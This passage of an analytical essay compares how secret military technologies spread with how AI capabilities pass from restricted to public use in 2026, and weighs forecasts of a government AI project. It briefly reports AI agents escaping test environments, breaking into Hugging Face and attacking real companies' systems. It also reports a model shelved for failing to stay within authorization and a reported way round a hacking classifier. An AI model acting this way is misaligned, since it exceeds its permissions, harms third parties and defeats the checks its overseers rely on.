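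These figures support the view that a new digital technology will spread quickly, but not that secret military origins make this more likely, because neither study separates military technologies from civilian ones. Fink and colleagues also selected technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted, so their average shows how long successful technologies took to spread but doesn't show how many others never did.

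### Did military money make the difference?

Another argument for the importance of military origins is that armed forces pay for technologies that private companies would not develop alone. In *Military Procurement and Technology Development*, Ruttan (2005) argues this about aircraft, nuclear power, computers, the internet and the space industry. He thinks that military research funding and equipment purchases both mattered.

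Military funding helped Boeing develop its first jet airliner, the 707. In the late 1940s, Boeing doubted that it would sell enough airliners to recover the cost of developing one. An Air Force contract for a jet tanker, to refuel bombers in flight, paid for much of the design work. Boeing later lost a competition to build a large military transport aircraft, but used its losing design as the starting point for the 747.

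Computing benefited in a similar way. By 1953 the US Army Signal Corps was paying for about half of Bell Labs' research on transistors, the small switches that replaced vacuum tubes. The Corps also helped several companies build factories. IBM made 54 computers for an air-defence system and later used that experience in its commercial machines. Military, nuclear and space programmes remained the main customers for semiconductors until well into the 1970s. Their orders let manufacturers improve their methods and cut costs before ordinary businesses wanted many chips.

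Ruttan thinks nuclear power would not have been developed at all without military support, and he accepts other historians' view that such support brought the modern computer forward by at least a decade. He says he could not have emailed his manuscript to a publisher in 2005 if the military had not supported computing and networks.

The claim about nuclear power is the most convincing, because it is hard to imagine a company paying for the Manhattan Project's factories to sell electricity. The other estimates are much less certain. In Britain, for example, civilian researchers were working on both computers and packet networks. Ruttan himself leaves open whether, without military demand, airlines would have had a mature propeller airliner like the Douglas DC-3 before the Second World War.

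His argument also rests on five examples in which the military mattered, and these can't show that important technologies generally need its help. His chapter on nuclear power begins with a counterexample, the electric power industry, which Thomas Edison and other private developers created without a military programme.

Even where he is right, his argument is about money rather than secrecy. The Pentagon could buy thousands of transistors from a company that also sold them to the public. His evidence supports the narrower claim that armed forces are valuable early customers because they will pay for a machine before it is cheap or reliable enough for anyone else.

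### What makes a technology spread?

The cases suggest five causes, which often work together.

**Proof that it works.** A successful demonstration makes rivals willing to spend more. Suppose a weapon would be worth ten times its cost, but a government thinks the project has only a one-in-twenty chance of working. The expected return is half the cost, so the government should refuse. If another country then tests the weapon, the government may raise its estimate to nine in ten, which makes the expected return nine times the cost. Hiroshima had this effect on Soviet plans. A demonstration can also point engineers towards a particular method, as news of Maiman's laser, which used a ruby and a flashlamp, did for rival teams. It helps less when people already believed the technology was possible but lacked the means to build it.

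**Independent discovery** often happens when people have the same published knowledge and face the same problem. GCHQ could keep its own papers on public-key cryptography secret, but it could not stop university researchers from working out the same mathematics. Similarly, in the 1950s, workers had to connect each transistor to a circuit by hand, and manufacturers wanted to avoid this. Ruttan recounts that Jack Kilby's team at Texas Instruments and a team at Fairchild Semiconductor independently invented the integrated circuit, which puts many electronic components on one chip, at about the same time. Keeping one team's work secret would have made little difference to the other. Independent discovery is most likely when an idea takes few resources to test.

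**Movement of people.** Experts who change jobs take their skills with them, including skills that are hard to write down. In 1946 former members of the US Navy's codebreaking organisation started Engineering Research Associates, which built the secret Atlas computer and then sold a version of it. After the Second World War the US Army brought over Wernher von Braun's German rocket team, along with its documents and most of the remaining V-2 missiles. According to Ruttan, early American work on missiles and satellites depended almost entirely on them. In January 1958 the team's organisation launched the first successful American satellite. This transfer was between governments, though, and services such as satellite communications reached the public only after further work.

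Governments sometimes release military technology because they decide that wider use is worth more than secrecy. The US Army published information about ENIAC, and President Clinton ended the deliberate errors in the civilian GPS signal. A government can also spread knowledge without intending to inform the public. The American armed forces wanted a second supplier for important electronic components so that they would not depend on one company. This "second sourcing" spread technical knowledge and helped new firms enter the industry.

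**Commercial demand.** Customers pay for the improvements that turn an expensive military device into a product, as surveyors did for GPS receivers.

Opening a technology to the public may not bring it into wide use if demand is weak. In 1960 the CIA and the Air Force recovered photographs from Corona, a secret satellite programme. A single successful mission covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 spy plane flights. NASA launched Landsat, a civilian earth-observation satellite, in 1972. In 1985 the government handed Landsat to a private company, which raised the price of an image from $400 to $4,000. Ruttan says this put the images beyond the reach of academic and independent users. There were too few commercial customers to support the system, and in 1992 Congress repealed the law that had commercialised it.

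### What slows it down or stops it?

When a technology needs a scarce material, such as the uranium or plutonium for a bomb, a government can guard that material. Public-key cryptography needs no such material because it runs on an ordinary computer. But scarcity can lessen over time, as it did when centrifuges made uranium enrichment more efficient.

A lack of tacit knowledge can slow even a rival who has the plans. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, sociologists of technology, interviewed American nuclear weapons designers in the 1990s. The designers used computer simulations that simplified what happens inside an exploding bomb, so they needed judgement to decide when to trust the results. They had acquired it by working with experienced colleagues and comparing predictions with real tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that this skill could disappear if countries stopped designing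 and testing weapons for long enough. Nuclear weapons might then be partly "uninvented", because a later generation would have to relearn much of the work even if it had all the documents.

They also pointed out that countries with help from an earlier bomb project did not build their own much faster. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos, yet its first test, in 1952, came more than five years after its 1947 decision to build a bomb. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American design and still needed about four years. This fits their argument but doesn't prove it, because both countries spent much of that time producing plutonium. The Nth Country Experiment also suggests that capable newcomers can design a crude bomb from published sources. Tacit knowledge is probably a greater obstacle to making compact, reliable weapons than to making a crude first bomb.

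The political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli also argue that modern weapons have become so complex that copying one has less of an advantage over inventing one than it used to. Their argument challenges the common assumption that copying is easier, and that spying through computer networks makes it easier still. An aircraft with more parts has many more ways for those parts to interfere with each other. For example, a change in an engine's temperature can affect the materials around it, and changing those materials can alter the aircraft's weight or how visible it is to radar. Stolen drawings show what the original designers chose, but often not what they tried and rejected, or how workers kept each part within its tolerances.

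Germany and China both tried to catch up with a rival's military technology. Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a new kind of battleship, in 1906, and Germany had comparable ships in service by the end of 1909. Germany could use shipyards, steelworks and skilled workers that it already had. China found it much harder to match American stealth fighters, particularly their engines, despite extensive spying and access to foreign technology, because it needed specialised laboratories, suppliers and testing facilities as well as plans.

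Two cases can't establish a general trend, and Germany in 1906 was probably closer to Britain industrially than China was to the United States when China began its stealth programme. Complexity also delayed China but didn't stop it. China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017, about twelve years after the American F-22.

Complexity and tacit knowledge mainly limit who can make a technology, not who can use it. Very few companies can build a jet airliner or an advanced computer chip, but billions of people use them because those companies want customers. Stealth aircraft are also hard to make, but the public can't buy them because there is no civilian demand and governments restrict sales.

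## How quickly do AI capabilities pass from restricted to public use?

In 2026, Anthropic took between two and three months to turn a restricted AI model into a product on general sale. Open-weight models took roughly four to seven months to match closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. But companies still withhold the abilities they consider most dangerous, and many workplaces are slow to make regular use of what is already on sale. These lags are separate and can differ greatly in length.

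### From a restricted preview to a public product

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that it did not plan to sell to the public. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had found thousands of serious ones, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access only to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic wanted them to repair their systems before attackers got similar models.

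On 2 June Anthropic offered access to about 150 more organisations. It wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a general release would need safeguards that no developer it knew of had built. A week later it announced that its safeguards were good enough and released Claude Fable 5 to the public.

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched the same day for the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Fable differs in its classifiers, which are separate AI systems that inspect each request. They pass requests about hacking, and about most topics in biology and chemistry, to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In its tests, the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on hacking tasks, but the tests did not include attempts to bypass the classifiers.

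Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months passed between the restricted preview and the public version. The public version came out 63 days after the April announcement. It had most of the model's abilities but lacked the one that had led Anthropic to restrict it.

The release lasted three days. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, presumably because it could not check everyone's nationality. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the order gave no details, but that officials seemed to have learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. As Anthropic understood it, the method was to ask the model to read a particular body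 of code and fix its flaws. The company objected that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. It had an interest in playing the problem down, but the government gave no competing technical account in its letter.

Two weeks later the government restored access to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for a small group of security firms and infrastructure providers. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed, among other conditions, to proactively look for and deal with security risks. Fable 5, the public version, returned worldwide on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Measured to that date, the lag was 85 days.

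OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has followed a similar pattern. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that in June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to government-approved customers. In September it began a much wider release of GPT-6 Astra, but the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. On 5 November it gave GPT-6 Cyber, a model built for finding and exploiting flaws, to a few vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* adds that OpenAI opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber the same day to everyone in its programme for authorised security work.

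Some models are never released. In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, went on sale nearly two months later. Customers waiting for a better Astra had only a short delay, but GPT-6.1 has no release lag. An average of only released models would leave it out, much as histories of military technology leave out abandoned projects.

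By November, the public no longer had to wait for a version that selected organisations already had, at least for ordinary work. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic released the two versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on the same day and at the same price. For hacking, only verified organisations could use the full model, seven months after the first announcement. Access to it had still widened a great deal, because security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access since 6 October, whereas in April Anthropic chose about 50 organisations itself.

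All these intervals start at a public announcement. A company may have used a model internally for weeks or months before that, and Anthropic's first partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks when it was announced. The time from first use to public use is therefore longer than 63 days, but outsiders can't measure how much longer.

### From closed models to open weights

GPT-2 was the first well-known case of an AI company withholding a language model. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full 1.5-billion-parameter model to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

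In August 2019, before OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, recent Brown University graduates Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published their own model of the same size. They had collected similar training text from the web and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Because OpenAI had described its method openly, withholding the parameters delayed public access to a comparable model by only about six months.

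Matching the best closed model became harder as models grew. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which compares models on a set of unusual programming problems, finds that open-weight models took more than a year to equal GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Meta's largest Llama 3 model finally did so. DeepSeek was much quicker to match OpenAI's move into reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. It released R1, the first really capable open-weight reasoning model, in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's first, o1-preview.

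R1 shocked American policymakers who, according to Langan Riekhof and Lin, had assumed that China could not produce competitive AI at scale. Investors were alarmed by how little computing DeepSeek claimed to have needed, and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI, lost nearly $600 billion in market value on 27 January. Both groups were surprised by who had built the model and how little computing it had reportedly needed, so their surprise does not show that they had forecast a longer lag for open-weight models.

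Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published a more systematic estimate in May 2026. They used the group's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they did the following:

1. They found the open-weight model with the highest index score so far.
2. They looked back through the record of the best models of any kind, for the most recent date when the leader was not significantly better than that open-weight model.
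3. They counted the days since then.

Open-weight models took an average of four months to reach the point where the older leader was not significantly better, which is a generous standard. Edwards and Emberson recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

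Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, shows why the rule for counting two models as level matters. Released in April 2026, it scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). The scores of Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro are each uncertain by several points in either direction, so the two models can count as level under a lenient rule but not under a strict one.

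The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability separately in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and had them attack simulated company networks. One simulated attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models of February. In the 32-step attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November.

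Others have measured the lag differently. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a general index compiled by the company Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a result from a visual reasoning test in which models answer questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

| What was compared | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's general index | Best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
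| Epoch's general index | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 by the strict rule |
| Artificial Analysis index | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI's 32-step attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Furniture photographs | Best available, 2026 | About 7 months |

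The estimates differ partly because they measure the gap at different times. The Artificial Analysis figure is for the day GLM-5.2 came out, and an open-weight model is closest to the leading models on its release day. Epoch's average also includes the weeks when closed models have moved ahead and no new open-weight model has appeared.

It is also unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. The lag on Epoch's general index rose from three months to four. AISI found that the lag for hacking shrank, having been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The results are compatible because they cover different skills and periods, but neither change is large enough to support a confident forecast.

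Epoch's figure is probably too low. Edwards and Emberson note that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public tests. Closed companies also keep some of their best models private, so the index can't include them. AISI's estimate may be too high, because it did little to get the best performance out of the open-weight models. AISI also warns that its simulated networks have no active defenders and that its tests measure only hacking skills.

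AISI compared open-weight models with closed ones from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought a jump in hacking ability. Open-weight models matched February's closed models in four months, but the first evidence suggests that April's will be harder to match. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's next model, on 41 flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model yet at hacking, but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin and could not complete the hardest stages.

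The current lag also depends on at least one developer being willing to release a good open-weight model. Alibaba, whose Qwen series includes many open-weight models, kept Qwen4-Max closed in November 2026. If other Chinese companies did the same, the lag could lengthen quickly even without a technical setback.

### Weights are easy to copy, but computing power is scarce

A model's weights, or parameters, are a computer file. When the government ordered Anthropic to act in June, the company could withdraw Fable 5 because customers used it on computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. Nobody could withdraw GLM-5.2 this way because people already have copies of its weights, and they can also remove its safeguards. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a hacking task but complied after being asked a few more times.

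Few households can run the largest open-weight models, even after downloading them, because the models have around a trillion parameters and need specialised servers. Most people who use them therefore pay a company to run them. The price can be very low. AISI estimated that one long run at its simulated attack cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with Claude Opus 4.5.

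Scarce computing power affects the newest closed models more. Anthropic expected so much demand for Fable 5 that it planned to include it in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks and then charge extra until it had enough capacity. It set this limit because it had too few chips to serve everyone at the normal price, not because of a government order or a need for secrecy.

A follower seems to need less computing than the leader did to train a model of similar ability. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-5, and that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴, about an eleventh as many, to train Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 on the index, against 150.0 for GPT-5. Epoch labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative, so the true ratio could be quite different.

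Part of the saving may come from distillation, training one model on another's answers. Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts to copy Claude this way, and one of Fable 5's classifiers is meant to detect them. If distillation works well, selling access to a model also helps competitors build their own. There is no close parallel among older technologies. Flying in an airliner, for example, does not teach passengers how to build one.

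### From availability to everyday use

ChatGPT spread quickly among individuals. OpenAI launched it in November 2022, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that two months later it had 100 million monthly users. By October 2025, OpenAI was reporting 800 million weekly users.

The best comparison with earlier technologies comes from the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who began surveying American adults for *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024). In August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's launch, about 55% of those aged 18 to 64 said they used generative AI, which produces text, images or code. About 20% of adults were using a computer at home or at work three years after IBM launched its personal computer in 1981. The economists find that about 30% were using the internet three years after its privatisation in 1995.

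The comparison favours AI partly because a computer cost thousands of dollars in 1984, while ChatGPT is free to anyone who already has a phone. AI can spread through devices and networks that were built as computers and the internet spread. The choice of starting dates also matters. ARPANET was already 26 years old in 1995, and programmers could pay to use OpenAI's language models from 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. Moving either date would change the result, although AI would probably still be ahead.

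User counts are also a poor measure of how much people use generative AI. Bick, Blandin and Deming estimate that it was involved in 5.7% of American working hours in August 2025, up from 4.1% nine months earlier, which is rapid growth from a low level.

Businesses have adopted AI more slowly than individuals. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. About 4% had in autumn 2023, and about 10% two years later. The Bureau then broadened the question from AI use in producing goods or services to use in any part of the business, and about 18% of firms said yes around the end of 2025. That share has since risen, but most firms still answer no. The survey counts a small shop the same as a large corporation, so it probably understates the share of employees whose firms use AI.

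The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect this slowness to continue. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between improvements in AI models, the products built on those models, and the time people and organisations take to change how they work. They think the last of these determines the overall speed. Factory owners, for example, gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and production lines around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially in medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous and regulators want evidence. They also give little weight to surveys that count somebody who asks a chatbot one question a week as an adopter.

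In August 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, disclosed that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users had been using its reasoning models each day, although these were much better at hard problems. The share rose to 7% within days of the launch of GPT-5, which could switch to reasoning automatically. Low use had been due more to people failing to pick the better model from a menu than to resistance to it, and the change to the product fixed part of that problem.

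Software is the clearest evidence against them. Stripe, a payments company, told Anthropic that during early testing Fable 5 made a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months. This is a customer's account in a product announcement, so the result may well be unusually good. The partners who received Mythos Preview in April also began using it immediately, and by early June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

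Later events fit Narayanan and Kapoor's argument fairly well. Anthropic reported that the hard part was now checking the flaws, telling the people responsible and getting repairs installed, much of which depends on human maintainers. The model had made finding flaws faster, which moved the delay to these later stages. The argument is therefore strongest for organisations with many such stages, and weaker for individuals and programmers, who can often start using a new model on the day it comes out.

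### Has any of this happened sooner than forecast?

Very few people seem to have published dated forecasts of these lags, and most of those that exist can't yet be scored.

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it expected many other AI companies to have models in the same class as Mythos "within 6 to 12 months", that is, between December 2026 and June 2027. OpenAI's latest hacking model suggests that at least one competitor has reached that class, but the forecast was about many companies. Anthropic also gave no test for whether a model belongs to the class.

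Two days later Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, said that open models might be only five to seven months behind the leading ones (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). This is close to the lag of four to seven months that AISI published in July, but it is less clear whether it was accurate as a forecast. If he meant that an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview five to seven months after April, one should have appeared between September and November. Kimi K3 fell short, and no published test appears to show that another model had succeeded by then.

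The Financial Times reported in December 2024 that OpenAI was aiming for a billion users within a year. OpenAI had 800 million in October 2025, so it probably fell just short. The billion-user figure was the company's own target rather than an independent forecast.

Anthropic had given no release date for Fable 5, and nobody outside the company appears to have published one, so there is no forecast against which to call the release early. It still looks like the best candidate for an early arrival, because it came a week after Anthropic had described the necessary safeguards as not yet built and would have surprised anyone relying on that statement.

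It is therefore too early to say that AI capabilities reach the public sooner than people predict. A useful forecast would name the capability, the kind of access and a date. For instance, someone could predict that by June 2027 an open-weight model will get as far as Mythos Preview did in AISI's 32-step attack, and AISI could test that prediction.

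## Does AI's commercial origin defeat the comparison?

Universities and companies developed modern AI mostly through published research, not as a secret military project, and the leading companies became secretive only later. The strong version of the comparison is therefore wrong about AI's past, but it could still be right about AI's future, because a field that starts in the open can become secret, as nuclear physics did in 1940.

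### From published papers to company secrets

Armed forces did pay for some early AI research. The US Navy funded the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt to develop the perceptron, an early neural network, and showed it to reporters in 1958. A neural network is a program that learns by adjusting the strength of many simple connections. From the 1960s the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, supported AI laboratories at several American universities, which published their results much as ARPANET's engineers did.

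More recent advances owe more to commerce. In 2012, researchers at the University of Toronto easily won an image-recognition contest with a neural network they had trained on two graphics cards made for video games. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. The field was still fairly open a year later. Horowitz (2018) pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that Google had made TensorFlow, its software for building AI, available to everyone. DeepMind, which Google owned, refused to work with armed forces.

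AI companies later began to publish less about their methods. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, design, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently worked at OpenAI, wrote in *Situational Awareness* that companies now kept secret the kinds of key methods they had published a couple of years earlier. But DeepSeek still publishes a good deal about how it trains its models.

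### What can a company keep secret?

Companies have taken over some of the secrecy that the historical comparison attributes to states, but they have weaker means of enforcing it.

| | State secrecy | Company secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to keep the secret? | Officials and contractors, and in some fields any inventor | Employees and business partners |
| What if an outsider makes the same discovery? | The government can sometimes forbid publication | The outsider can use or publish it |
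| Can the work's existence stay hidden? | Yes, sometimes for decades | Yes, until the company needs customers |
| What usually ends it? | A government decision, a leak or a rival's discovery | A product launch, a departing employee or a rival's discovery |

The US government could silence private inventors through its wartime patent orders and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, but a company has no such power over strangers. American law punishes people who steal trade secrets, and in March 2024 prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with taking AI files while secretly working with Chinese companies. But the law does not protect a trade secret from anyone who works it out independently. California, where most of the leading American AI companies are based, refuses to enforce most contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Researchers who change employers take their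 tacit knowledge with them, even though they can't legally take documents.

Companies also need to sell something eventually. The Wright brothers hid their aeroplane for two and a half years, then flew it in public because buyers wanted to see it. Anthropic turned its restricted Mythos model into a public product in about three months. GCHQ, which had no customers, kept public-key cryptography secret for almost 28 years.

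This commercial pressure would weaken if a company could earn more by using a model than by selling it. For example, a company might keep its best model to help build the next one, and outsiders might not know it existed. But as long as companies earn most of their money from customers, their secrets should reach the public sooner than state secrets. This is a reason to expect early access to AI, but it doesn't come from the comparison with secret military projects.

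### The case for a government project

Aschenbrenner thinks the state will take over before AI development is finished. He forecasts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would more or less voluntarily merge their efforts, a few hundred of their researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and electricity. He thinks this could happen without nationalisation, with the companies working for the Pentagon on contract, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

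His most persuasive reason is security. He doubts that any private company could stop a determined foreign intelligence service from copying its models, and he thinks protecting them would take vetting, monitoring and guarded buildings that only a government could provide. He also thinks an AI much more capable than people would be a military weapon, and that no chief executive should command one alone. In *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, makes a similar argument. He points out that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared the most powerful AI systems to nuclear material that could be made into weapons, and asks why companies may own such systems when they may not own a nuclear bomb.

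The project that Aschenbrenner describes would keep its methods secret, but probably not its existence. He thinks the government should not hide it from Congress, as it hid the Manhattan Project from Congress and even the vice president, and he suggests that the Senate confirm its leaders. He expects companies to develop civilian uses once the most dangerous period is over, as they did with nuclear power. If he is right, AI's later history will still fit the comparison, with state secrecy first and wide public use afterwards.

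### What have governments done so far?

American officials have often invoked the Manhattan Project when discussing AI. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes the US-China commission's 2024 call for a "program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" on a visit to Oak Ridge, where the original project enriched uranium.

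President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The order compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, according to *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), a hostile opinion piece in Common Dreams. But the order mainly directed the Energy Department to connect its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in a platform for AI research, and did not put the government in charge of the leading companies' models.

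The government came closer to controlling those models in 2026. The Free Press reported in June that Trump had signed an order, a weaker version of one planned for May, asking some companies to let officials review powerful new models 30 days before release. Ten days after he signed it, the government issued the order that made Anthropic switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government can evidently shut down a commercial model within a day without owning it, though it lifted this ban within weeks.

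Over the summer, OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then found that its models had attacked real companies' systems during tests. In September Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins". On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

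The table compares Aschenbrenner's expectations with the record to early October 2026.

| Aschenbrenner's expectation in 2024 | Record |
|---|---|
| Officials ask in about 2026 or 2027 whether they need a Manhattan Project for AGI | A commission recommended one in November 2024, earlier than he expected |
| AI does something frightening, such as hacking critical systems on its own | Partly: agents broke into companies' systems, without causing large-scale harm |
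| The leading companies merge their efforts | They were still competing, and Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public |
| Public open models trail the leaders by a couple of years | The lag was about four to seven months |
| The government project is under way by 2028 at the latest | Not yet due |

He mentioned the lag of a couple of years only in passing and was describing the period just before AGI, so he may still prove right. For now, open-weight models are much closer to the leading models than he expected.

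The lack of a merged project by October 2026 is only weak evidence against the main forecast, because the American government was also slow to start on the bomb. Albert Einstein wrote to the president about it in 1939, but Aschenbrenner recounts that Enrico Fermi at first received just $6,000 and that officials ignored a crucial British report for months. The full effort began only in December 1941.

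A more serious problem is that the forecast of "some form of government AGI project" could mean almost anything. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, but counting those contracts as a Manhattan Project would make the forecast meaningless. A fair test would be whether officials decide what the leading companies may train and whether the researchers need security clearances.

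### Is AI more like electricity or a bomb?

Critics of the forecast reply that Aschenbrenner's reasoning would also have implied a Manhattan Project for electricity. Private companies developed electricity and armies bought it, even though factories need it to make every tank and missile, and a country without it would lose to one that has it. Much the same is true of steel. Even computing, which had secret wartime projects, soon became an ordinary industry with the military among its customers.

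Governments did not need to control those whole industries to protect their military secrets. A stealth bomber depends on ordinary electricity and on an industry that also makes jet engines for airliners. The government keeps the bomber's design and the last stages of production secret, which is enough to stop a rival from copying it. Similarly, an army could buy a commercial AI model and add its own secret data and software. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the government oversees so much of the work, from the fissile material to the finished bomb.

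This argument works only if a model needs a lot of additional secret work to become militarily useful. In 2024, Aschenbrenner himself provided some evidence that models did need a lot of additional work. GPT-4 alone solved about 2% of the problems in a test based on real software bugs, but other companies' systems, which combined a similar model with software that let it work through a task in steps, solved 14–23%.

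The events of 2026 suggest that hacking differs from other military uses of AI. Only separate classifiers stop Fable 5's users from using it to hack, so someone who stole the weights could run the model without the classifiers and would probably have most of its hacking ability at once. An army would still need its own data, equipment and trained staff to plan a battle or run a supply system with the model. The electricity comparison may therefore hold for most military uses but not for hacking, the use that currently worries governments most.

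### What the bomb's builders did not have to consider

The historian Adam Tooze thinks the nuclear comparison misses how AI makes money. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), which summarises his Financial Times column of 2 October, he repeats a colleague's point that cancelling the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market, whereas stopping the AI boom might. He also suspects that people find historical comparisons comforting because they already know how past events turned out.

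In the column, which Al Bayan published in Arabic, Tooze traces AI to Silicon Valley's search engines and advertising systems. Technology companies first paid for it from their large cash reserves, then turned to Wall Street as the costs grew, whereas the Manhattan Project was a model of state-run industrial policy. Oppenheimer had no financial stake in the atomic bomb, but when the heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation, people immediately suspect them of trying to protect their market position.

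Budgets support Tooze's point about who pays. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* puts the Pentagon's request for AI at about $1.8 billion in 2024, up from roughly $800 million in 2021. In nominal dollars, the entire Manhattan Project cost about as much as the 2024 request, but the economy was then less than a hundredth as large.

But private interests also had a stake in the nuclear arms race. Tooze himself cites a Brookings Institution estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion on it between 1940 and 1996, in 1990s dollars. Much of this went to contractors, who tried to keep Washington alarmed. The important difference is that nuclear contractors sold only to the government, while AI companies also have millions of private customers. If a government reserved the best models for itself, it would take a product away from voters and businesses and hurt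 investors. Tooze mainly worries that commercial interests will make AI hard to slow down, but they would also make a secret government project harder to set up and help the public keep its access.

A September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article, cited here from Minval Politika's Russian translation, argues that AI has not yet had its equivalent of Hiroshima. According to the article, the recent escapes from test environments are unlikely to produce lasting political pressure on their own, because they were remote from most people's lives and did no large-scale damage. Aschenbrenner also thinks that governments will act only after a shock. He expects one in time, but the article warns against waiting for it.

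The article also questions whether states controlled nuclear weapons as well as people remember. South Korea and Taiwan abandoned their programmes under heavy American pressure, but India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan built bombs anyway. On this view, comparing AI with the bomb encourages too much confidence in treaties and inspectors, particularly as AI is harder to track than uranium. This is a good objection to copying nuclear policy, which many of the works Hatz reviews recommend in some form. It is a weaker objection to Aschenbrenner's forecast, which depends on governments wanting control rather than keeping it.

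### One person with the button

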